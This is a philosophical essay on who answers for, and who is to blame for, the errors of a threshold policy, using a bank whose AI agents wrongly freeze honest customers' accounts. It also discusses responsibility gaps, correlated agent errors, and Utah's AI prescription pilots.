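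The explanation also cannot be that the manager thought too little of the victims in particular. Suppose that one of the frozen accounts belongs to the manager's own mother, whom the manager would have done anything to spare. She has still suffered from an unjustified threshold. Telling her "I didn't know it was you" might save the relationship, but it does not excuse the choice of threshold. Lewinsohn concludes that our practices of holding one another to account, not the victims' interests or rights, ultimately settle who is entitled to an apology or a remedy.

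If that is right, we can ask which practice would work best. Some lawyers would let everyone at risk bring a claim. Gerecke argues in *Risk Exposure as Injury* that courts should treat exposure to a risk as an injury in itself, because the usual all-or-nothing rules about causation often produce injustice. In *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass Exposure Cases*, Rosenberg thinks that deterrence is the strongest reason for allowing such claims, and perhaps the only one. The bank would owe the same total under each of these approaches.

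| Who has a claim | Number of people | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| Victims whom B would have spared | 7,840 | $200 |
| All victims, in proportion to the probability | 9,800 | $160 |
| All honest customers | 980,000 | $1.60 |

A rule that pays everyone at risk would deter the manager just as well, but the woman who lost $200 would get $1.60, the same as a neighbour who noticed nothing. The neighbour has some complaint too. Lewinsohn tentatively suggests, in support of Andrews' Rule, that a person who is careless about human beings in general shows disregard for everyone who is merely another human being to them. The manager knows most customers only as account numbers. That seems a good reason for the neighbour to demand an explanation and a better threshold, but it gives the manager little reason to apologise to her, because her account was never frozen.

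### Two managers with the same error rate

Suppose managers at two identical banks both choose A. If the customers' risks are independent, each bank's yearly total varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(980,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 98.

One bank might easily freeze 9,700 honest people's accounts while the other freezes 9,900. The unluckier manager has 200 more victims but made the same decision on the same evidence.

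Thomas Nagel made such cases famous in the 1970s in his discussion of moral luck. We blame a drunk driver who kills a child far more than one who gets home safely, although the only difference may be that a child ran into the road. Michael Zimmerman answered by separating how much a person is to blame from how many things they are to blame for. The driver who kills is to blame for a death as well as for driving drunk, but he is no worse a person than the other driver and deserves no more censure. On this view, the unluckier manager has 200 more people to answer to but is no more blameworthy. That seems right, and it explains why the extra victims matter without making the manager's character depend on chance.

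Luck also matters less to the total as the number of customers grows. At a 1% yearly rate, a small bank with 100 honest customers has a 37% chance of going a year without a wrong freeze, and its manager might then conclude that the threshold was harmless. At the large bank, 98 is only 1% of the expected total, so choosing the rate comes close to choosing the number of wrong freezes.

However, the customers' risks may not be independent, because an employer that changes its payroll system can make a hundred people's accounts look suspicious on the same morning. If all the wrong freezes came in such groups of a hundred, the standard deviation would be about 985. The severity of the harm also doesn't average out in the same way. One manager's 9,800 victims may all get by, while at the other bank a man can't pay for his medicine and dies.

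A bad year can also be evidence that the error rate has changed. If the risks are independent, a total of 10,100 is about three standard deviations above the average and would happen by chance about once in 800 years. A manager who sees that figure should suspect that the true rate is no longer 1%. If they do nothing, they are to blame for ignoring the warning, not for bad luck.

Bernard Williams, whose paper Nagel was replying to, used the term "agent-regret" for a feeling that people can properly have even when they are not at fault. For example, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a passenger or bystander would not, because he was the one who did it. Other people will try to comfort him by telling him he couldn't have helped it, but they would think something was wrong with him if he agreed too quickly.

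A manager who chose B for good reasons is in some ways like the lorry driver, because 1,960 honest people still suffered from what the manager did. Nobody could regret each of the 1,960 cases separately, and a manager who tried would soon be unfit for the job. But if one of these people calls and the manager can only say that the policy performed as expected, something is missing from that answer, because a bystander could have given it.

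Another difference is that the driver didn't expect to hit anyone that morning, whereas the manager knew roughly how many people the policy would hurt and went ahead. If the manager regrets the errors every year but never looks for a better check, the regret can look insincere. Lewinsohn notes that philosophers who judge actions by the evidence available at the time often use agent-regret to explain guilt that people feel without being at fault. But managers should not describe their guilt about the 7,840 errors they could have avoided as mere agent-regret.

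### Four ways to answer the woman

The argument from the manager's choice can lead to four positions. The table compares what each implies for a manager who chose A without good reason and for one who chose B because it was the best policy available.

| Position | Manager who chose A | Manager who chose B |
|---|---|---|
| To blame for every error | 9,800 freezes | 1,960 freezes |
| Responsible for excess errors only | 7,840 freezes | None |
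| Responsible for the policy but for no single error | The choice of A | The choice of B |
| Answerable for every error, to blame for excess errors | Answers for 9,800, to blame for 7,840 | Answers for 1,960, to blame for none |

Blaming the manager for every error has the advantage that no victim is told her freeze does not count. But it treats a careful manager as a wrongdoer 1,960 times a year for choosing the best policy available. It would treat doctors who run screening programmes and every honest judge the same way. It also gives people less reason to choose well, because they expect blame whatever they choose.

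If the manager is responsible only for the excess errors, careful managers need not fear blame, but the bank owes no explanation to the 1,960 people whom B would also have harmed. Those people went without their money for as long as anyone else affected. They also have good reason to want to know whether B was the best policy, and a manager who owed them no explanation could avoid the question by declaring that it was.

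If managers were responsible only for the policy, because a policy is what they chose, responsibility would disappear as the number of victims grew, and the poisoner at the well could use the same defence. A clerk who froze one innocent woman's account by hand on poor evidence would have to answer to her, while a manager who did the same thing to 9,800 people through a threshold would answer to none of them.

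The remaining position separates answerability from blame. The manager owes every victim an explanation, but owes an admission of fault only for excess errors, which the best policy would have avoided. Similarly, surgeons must explain a death on the operating table to the family whether or not they made a mistake. If the bank has kept the scores, the manager can tell which errors were excess. He should explain to a customer with a score above B why the best policy would still have frozen her account, and admit to a customer with a score between the thresholds that the bank was wrong to freeze hers.

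This position has problems too. It requires a judgement about which policy was best, and the manager has an interest in setting that standard low, so somebody else should be able to challenge it. When the alternative was a different model, the manager may be to blame for 7,840 errors without being able to tell any particular victim that hers was one of them. Explanations also take little effort, so a bank could discharge its duty with a form letter. Still, these problems make the position hard to apply fairly, whereas the other three positions give the wrong answer even when all the facts are known.

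### When a board, a manager and a vendor share the choice

One person rarely sets a threshold alone. Suppose a vendor supplies the model with a default threshold that wrongly freezes 0.6% of honest customers, or 5,880 people. The board then sets a target for missed frauds, and the manager lowers the threshold to A to meet it. Porter and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people influence a system that it is hard to trace responsibility fairly to any of them.

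If everyone involved is to blame for every error they helped to cause, all three share the blame for most of the freezes. Under the causation test that Porter and colleagues use, responsibility does not shrink as more people join in. If nine directors vote seven to two for the target, any five of the seven votes are enough to pass it, and each of the seven directors belongs to some group of five in which every vote was necessary. None of them can therefore use the familiar excuse that the target would have passed without them.

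We can separate the contributions if we count only excess errors. The vendor's default accounts for 3,920 wrong freezes beyond B's 1,960, and lowering it to A accounts for another 3,920. If the score is fixed, the bank can also tell which customers belong to which group. Responsibility for the two groups overlaps, though, because the manager could have raised the vendor's threshold and didn't. The manager is therefore responsible for all 7,840 excess errors, and the vendor for at most half of them. The board is responsible for the half that its target produced, and for the rest too if it knew about the default and didn't change it.

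If responsibility attaches only to the policy, the bank as an institution will tend to bear it. Porter and colleagues accept that institutions can be morally responsible, but they think an institution's responsibility consists in the responsibility of the people in it. A bank that accepted full responsibility while none of its directors or staff accepted any would offer the woman very little.

If we separate answerability from blame, each party can answer for its own part. The vendor should explain what it told the bank about honest customers, the board should explain why it chose the target, and the manager should explain why they didn't object. How much blame each deserves depends on what they knew and what they could change. Porter and colleagues say that nobody's job should include tasks that conflict with their moral duties. If the board demanded fewer missed frauds and refused to pay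 for clerks or a better model, it left the manager with little choice but A, and the directors deserve much of the blame. The manager could still have told them that the target would leave 7,840 honest people without access to their money.

The woman should not have to sort any of this out. She has an account with the bank and no dealings with the vendor, so the bank should answer her first and settle its argument with the vendor afterwards.

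## What changes when AI agents decide the cases

Suppose the bank had hired clerks instead of AI agents and told them to freeze every account that scores above threshold A. The clerks also wrongly freeze 9,800 accounts a year. In 9,000 of these cases, the clerk does exactly what the manager asked, and it would be harsh to blame the clerk. In the other 800, the clerk makes a mistake, perhaps by typing the wrong account number or overlooking a note in the file.

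A careless clerk deserves some blame for such a slip. If AI agents make the same 800 slips, no clerk was careless, and it is unclear what happens to the clerk's share of the blame. It might pass to the manager, rest with the agents or disappear.

The puzzle is partly an illusion, because it assumes a fixed amount of blame that somebody has to carry. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), follows Michael Zimmerman in rejecting this assumption. One person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people become responsible, and by the same reasoning it doesn't have to grow when someone leaves. A manager who gives clerks eighty files an hour is already to blame for the slips this causes, as are any clerks who were careless. The manager is also to blame if the agents slip because he or she skipped the testing. But if 800 slips are as few as any affordable system would make, none of them are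 excess errors, and there may be nobody to blame for them.

A clerk who has to freeze the same nurse's account for the third time may complain to the manager or quietly refuse. When the bank replaces its clerks with AI agents, it also loses this check, because the agents will do neither unless someone has designed them to raise such cases. The manager therefore has to notice the problems that the clerks used to notice.

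Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that today's systems bear no moral responsibility, but that future ones might bear a little if they came to act out of real concern for others. Until then, she traces responsibility to the people who delegated the task, including those who designed, approved or deployed the system. They are to blame if they were negligent, or if their purpose did not justify the risk they imposed. On this test, the manager's blame depends on the reasons for choosing A, not on whether clerks or agents carried out the freezes.

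### Too little responsibility or too much

Many philosophers think that delegation to machines can leave nobody responsible. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, set out his argument roughly as follows:

1. People often cannot control or predict what a system will do if it goes on learning while in use.
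2. People are responsible for what a system does only if they can sufficiently control and predict it.
3. So nobody is responsible for some of what these systems do.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers did not tell it to do this, and the officer who sent it could not have known it would. Sparrow thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the officer, and pointless to punish the aircraft.

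The second premise of Matthias's argument does not specify what people have to predict. The manager can predict about 9,800 wrong freezes a year, but not that the agents will freeze a particular woman's account on the day her rent is due. A manager of clerks is in the same position, since nobody can predict which clerk will mistype which number. If responsibility required a prediction of each error, hardly anyone who runs a large organisation would be responsible for its routine mistakes.

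It also doesn't matter much that nobody can explain how the agents reached a particular decision. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. A doctor who knows that one patient in a hundred will get a severe rash can't plead ignorance when a patient gets one, even if nobody knows why that patient did. The doctor needed to know only how likely the rash was and how bad it would be.

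Lang and colleagues consider a reply of this kind, based on factory quality control. If a factory may ship batches in which 2.5% of the goods are defective, perhaps a hospital may use a system that misdiagnoses 2.5% of patients. They object that this assumes the standard is good enough to make the harm permissible. That is a fair objection to using a known error rate as a defence. Here, however, the known rate is evidence against the manager, because it shows that the manager expected the harm, whether or not it was permissible. Lang and colleagues also say that everyone involved knows the margin of error beforehand, and they call the resulting gaps "foreseen but unintended".

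They still think that a gap remains, because nobody can anticipate when the error will occur or which patient it will affect. They propose that people take on responsibility voluntarily. The developers would answer for anticipating and correcting errors, and the hospital for explaining the system's advice and for harm already done. This division is sensible, but it is too generous to the bank, because a manager who knowingly chose A when B was better is already responsible to the victims, whether or not he volunteers to be.

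Kiener thinks the real problem is that too many people are answerable for the harm AI systems cause, rather than too few. On his view, people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they did nothing wrong. He applies this to Williams's lorry driver, who owes the child's parents an account of what happened although he drove carefully. When an AI system causes harm, its engineers, testers, users and regulators may all meet both conditions. We then can't call on all of them to answer for it because there are too many, and calling on only a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

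The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement the driver made. But the manager would be answerable even on Shoemaker's stricter view, because the 1% rate reflects a judgement about how many honest customers' accounts the bank may freeze to stop a given number of frauds.

For the same reason, starting with the manager is not arbitrary. Kiener allows that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that approaching them first can be right. A tester who checked one part of the model can say only what she checked, while the manager can say why the bank accepted the error rate and can change it. Kiener leaves open whether anyone is also to blame. He suggests that we might have little further need for blame if people reliably answered for the harm they caused, but he accepts that an investigation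 can reveal a fault that deserves it. The victims of the 7,840 excess errors would probably want the bank to admit its fault as well as explain itself.

### Errors that no rate describes

Knowing an error rate meets the knowledge condition only for the errors included in that rate. Suppose the bank tested its agents only on old cases where the customers wrote in English. If the agents misread Polish payslips, the 1% figure does not include those errors. The manager did not foresee them, but a test on two hundred Polish payslips would have revealed them, so the manager's ignorance is negligent.

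Other errors are much harder to look for. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) call an error strange if it results from a detail of the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant, and if it would strike people who knew the truth as wildly wrong. In a famous example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Strange errors also occur with ordinary, unaltered photographs.

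A lower error rate doesn't always make a system the better choice, because its errors may be strange. Rathkopf and Heinrichs compare a cancer specialist who gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right with an AI system that gets 990 right. We know roughly what a specialist's mistakes look like, because we make similar ones ourselves, but the AI system's ten mistakes may be of a completely different kind. If each did five times as much harm on average as one of the specialist's fifty, the system would do as much harm in total as the specialist.

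Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a mistake can be radical when a system has only two answers to choose from. An agent that can only freeze an account or leave it alone can therefore make few strange errors. If the bank also lets its agents close accounts, write to employers and report people to the police, an unusual character in a payment reference might lead an agent to close the accounts of everyone who lives at the customer's address. A clerk would not do that, and testing the agent for wrongful freezes would not have predicted it.

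People are normally to blame for ignorance if they failed to do something that would have removed it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that nothing would have removed this ignorance, because there is no general theory of which details cause strange errors. No one may therefore be to blame for some harm, so they recommend schemes that compensate victims without having to establish blame, alongside the search for people who are to blame. At the bank, the family whose accounts the agent closed should get their money back and receive compensation before anyone works out why it happened.

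The manager did foresee such errors in a general sense, since everyone who uses these systems knows that some unforeseen failures will occur. Rathkopf and Heinrichs say that people who know about strange errors should include them in their risk analysis. But this general knowledge isn't enough to make people blameworthy for whatever goes wrong. Anyone who builds a bridge or cooks for guests has it too, and if it were enough, nobody could ever be innocently surprised by a failure.

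The general knowledge matters because some precautions work against failures that nobody can describe in advance. The manager could limit the agents to actions that the bank can reverse, cap the number of accounts they may act on in an hour, and keep a fund for compensation. If the manager let the agents close accounts permanently and without limit, the manager is to blame for the extent of the damage, although not for the strange error itself. If the bank hears about one household and does nothing, it also can't excuse the same error against a second household as unforeseen.

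### Why an agent's error rate moves

The error rate at a given threshold can change even if the threshold doesn't. Suppose the number of fraudulent accounts at the bank falls from 20,000 to 10,000, and the agents still catch 90% of them and freeze 1% of honest customers' accounts. They now freeze 9,000 fraudulent accounts and 9,900 honest ones. The share of freezes that are wrong has risen from 35% to 52%, even though the agents haven't changed. The error rate can also change when fraudsters change their methods or vendors update their models.

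Errors also compound when agents do more than compare a score with a threshold. Suppose an agent investigates each suspicious account in fifty steps, such as looking up a payee or reading a message, and a mistake at any step spoils the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole investigation succeeds with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

If an update lowers each step's success rate to 98%, the chance that the whole investigation succeeds falls to 36%. For that chance to be 99%, an agent could fail at only about one step in 5,000. Real agents can notice and correct some of their earlier mistakes, so this calculation isn't a forecast, but it shows that a change too small to notice in one step can make the whole investigation much less likely to succeed.

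Longer tasks are harder for current systems. METR, a research organisation, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. According to its May 2026 figures, Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time and tasks of about three hours 80% of the time. These were mostly software tasks, so the figures do not apply to banking, but a manager who tests agents on short, simple cases should expect more errors on long ones.

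A bank might hope to reduce errors by having several agents vote on each freeze. This works well if the agents make different mistakes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this by collecting 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. When they ran the same model several times, its errors fell on nearly the same cases, with a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority vote among three runs was barely better than a single run. Freely downloadable models from different families did better, but the correlation between their errors was still about 0.6.

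Li and Hai also show how much a vote can achieve at best. If each agent is right with probability p and the correlation is ρ, then even an unlimited number of agents will reach the wrong majority verdict with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this comes to about 14%. Three agents with unrelated errors would do better, because their majority would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The formula assumes that all the agents are equally accurate and equally correlated, which real ones are not.

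The correlation also affects how many votes the bank should require before it freezes an account. Allowing for it changed the best number in about 41% of Li and Hai's comparisons. But most of the improvement over a simple majority came from weighing how bad each kind of error is, which cut losses by about 13%. Allowing for the correlation cut them by another 3 percentage points.

Correlated errors are especially bad for customers who appeal. If a tired clerk rejects the woman's payslips, she can ring again tomorrow and may get someone more careful. If a second copy of the same model reviews the first copy's decision, it will probably repeat the mistake. Clerks trained on the same manual share some mistakes too, and Li and Hai did not test clerks. But a bank shouldn't count a review by the same model as a safeguard until it has checked how often the review changes a wrong decision.

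### When the logs show who

At the end of the first year, the manager looks through the appeals and the agents' logs. About 20,000 honest customers receive irregular payments from abroad, and the agents wrongly froze the accounts of 4,000 of them. They also wrongly froze the accounts of 5,800 of the other 960,000 honest customers. The risk of a wrong freeze was therefore 20% in the first group and 0.6% in the second.

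In January the manager had only what Simons calls statistical knowledge. Now the manager knows what kind of person the agents tend to harm, as the police chiefs did when they went back to the old face-matching threshold. A one in five risk is well short of practical certainty, but it is much closer to it than a one in a hundred risk is. If the manager keeps the policy unchanged, the policy needs a justification that the bank could offer to these customers in particular.

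The manager knows even more when the customer is one the bank has already cleared. Suppose a clerk lifts the freeze on the woman's account but changes nothing else. Her payments next month look the same and the agents run on the same model, so they will very probably freeze her account again. The manager now knows her name and what will happen to her, which is individualized knowledge in Simons's sense. The manager also has a month to prevent it, unlike the man who walked away from the rifle on a timer.

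The bank could revise the policy without exempting everyone who is paid from abroad, an exemption that fraudsters would soon exploit. A clerk could call flagged customers in this group before the agents freeze their accounts. If the agents flag 4,000 honest customers and 1,000 fraudsters, the calls would take 1,250 hours at fifteen minutes each, less than a year's work for one person. For customers it has already cleared, the bank could record the explanation and tell the agents not to act on the same pattern again.

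### Measuring, revising and stopping

The manager therefore still has duties after choosing a threshold. The first is to measure the agents' errors, which takes fairly little work. If clerks investigate a random 500 frozen accounts each month and find that 35% of the holders are honest, the true share is probably within about four percentage points of 35%. The sample has to include people who never appealed. The bank also has to check some accounts that the agents left alone, or it won't learn how many frauds they missed.

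A duty to stop is harder to carry out, because stopping also harms people. At threshold A the agents prevent about 49 frauds a day. The manager should therefore decide in advance what result would trigger a stop and what the bank would do instead, such as switching to threshold B or having clerks ring every customer before a freeze. A manager who sets the limit after seeing bad figures will be tempted to choose one that the figures have not quite reached.

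An obvious objection to these duties is that if learning whom the agents harm makes a manager more blameworthy, the safest way to avoid blame is to delete the logs. A careful manager who reads them would be more to blame than one who never looks and so has only statistical knowledge.

Deliberate ignorance is itself a fault, which is part of the answer. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act "benighting" if it culpably leaves the person who does it less able to know what they are doing, and deleting the logs is a clear example. But some incentive to stay ignorant remains, because knowingly freezing an innocent woman's account again seems worse than doing it through neglect. A cynical manager might therefore prefer to be guilty of neglect.

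Another weakness in the objection is that a manager who studies the logs and fixes the problem is less to blame than one who never looked. Extra blame falls only on a manager who finds out and then does nothing. Even so, managers who expect that they can't afford a fix will have a reason not to look. It is therefore better for someone other than the manager to decide whether the bank must measure its errors and how it must report them.

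### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has tried this with AI systems that prescribe drugs. A state office can suspend certain rules for a company while it tests a product under supervision. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The agreement covered 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In the first phase, doctors review every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, they review every renewal soon after it reaches the pharmacy, and in the third, they check only a random sample.

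Before the launch, Doctronic told the state that its system's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases (Medical Economics, 2026). But choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on an old drug, and the pilot's early results were lower. The Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system requested more information in the remaining cases, and doctors thought it too cautious in 31% of them.

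Out of 1,000 requests, then, doctors would disagree with about 65 of the 720 recommended renewals, and would think the system too cautious with about 87 of the other 280 patients. In some of these disagreements the doctor may be the one who is wrong, and not all of them are dangerous. An early update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page put the risk from the reported disagreements at no more than "minor-to-moderate" and recorded no serious safety incidents. That rating relied on analyses that Doctronic supplied.

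In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but it stressed that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The state later dropped two drugs from the list. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the system should have access to patients' existing health records. A threshold-setter owes these kinds of revision, though one might have expected the question about health records to come up before the launch.

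A newer pilot has published criteria for reducing supervision. Since 5 October 2026, an app made by Nolla Health has chosen acne creams and gels for patients in Utah, including people who have never had a prescription for them. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), doctors check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of them once a month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the app can move to the next stage only if doctors agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it never misses a "hard stop", meaning a patient who must not have the drug. In October, Origo reported that doctors were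 still checking every case in both the Doctronic and the Nolla pilots, so Utah had approved prescribing without prior review before it had any experience of the practice.

Requiring 95% agreement over the first hundred patients is a good idea, but a hundred patients are too few to show much. An app with a true agreement rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100 by luck. The rule that the app must catch every hard stop, meaning a reason not to take the drug, is also weaker than it sounds. If only ten of the hundred patients have one, an app that misses one in ten on average would still catch all ten about 35% of the time. The state may reasonably accept this uncertainty for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but the same test would be a poor one for heart drugs.

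Responsibility for mistakes is less clear than the stages of review. Nolla's agreement protects the company and its doctors only from enforcement of certain state rules. According to Holland & Knight, it does not shield them from liability or lower the standard of care patients can expect. Medical Economics reports that Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI system, aiming to hold it to a standard comparable to a human clinician's. Such insurance normally pays only when the insured party is legally liable, so it may not help a patient the system harms when nobody is at fault. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* warns that the law on liability for the decisions of such systems is not yet settled.

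Each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name, even though no person writes it. Once the monthly spot-checks begin, no doctor will review most of these prescriptions. The clinician can explain how the spot-checks work, but the company and the state should explain why 95% was high enough, because they agreed on that figure.

### Europe's duty to declare accuracy

The European Union's AI Act will require something similar for a much wider range of systems. Article 15 obliges companies that sell high-risk AI systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and how they measured that accuracy. High-risk uses include hiring and deciding who gets credit. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

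The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no general minimum, and the company must declare the figure to the organisation that buys the system, not to the people the system affects. A single figure could also mislead. If 2% of cases warranted a freeze, a bank that froze nobody could declare an accuracy of 98%. The instructions must also cover performance for particular groups where appropriate, which would help a buyer find the customers who are paid from abroad.

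Organisations that use a high-risk system will have to monitor it, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank in the example would probably have none of these duties, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The manager would therefore have to measure and publish the wrong freezes without the Act requiring it.
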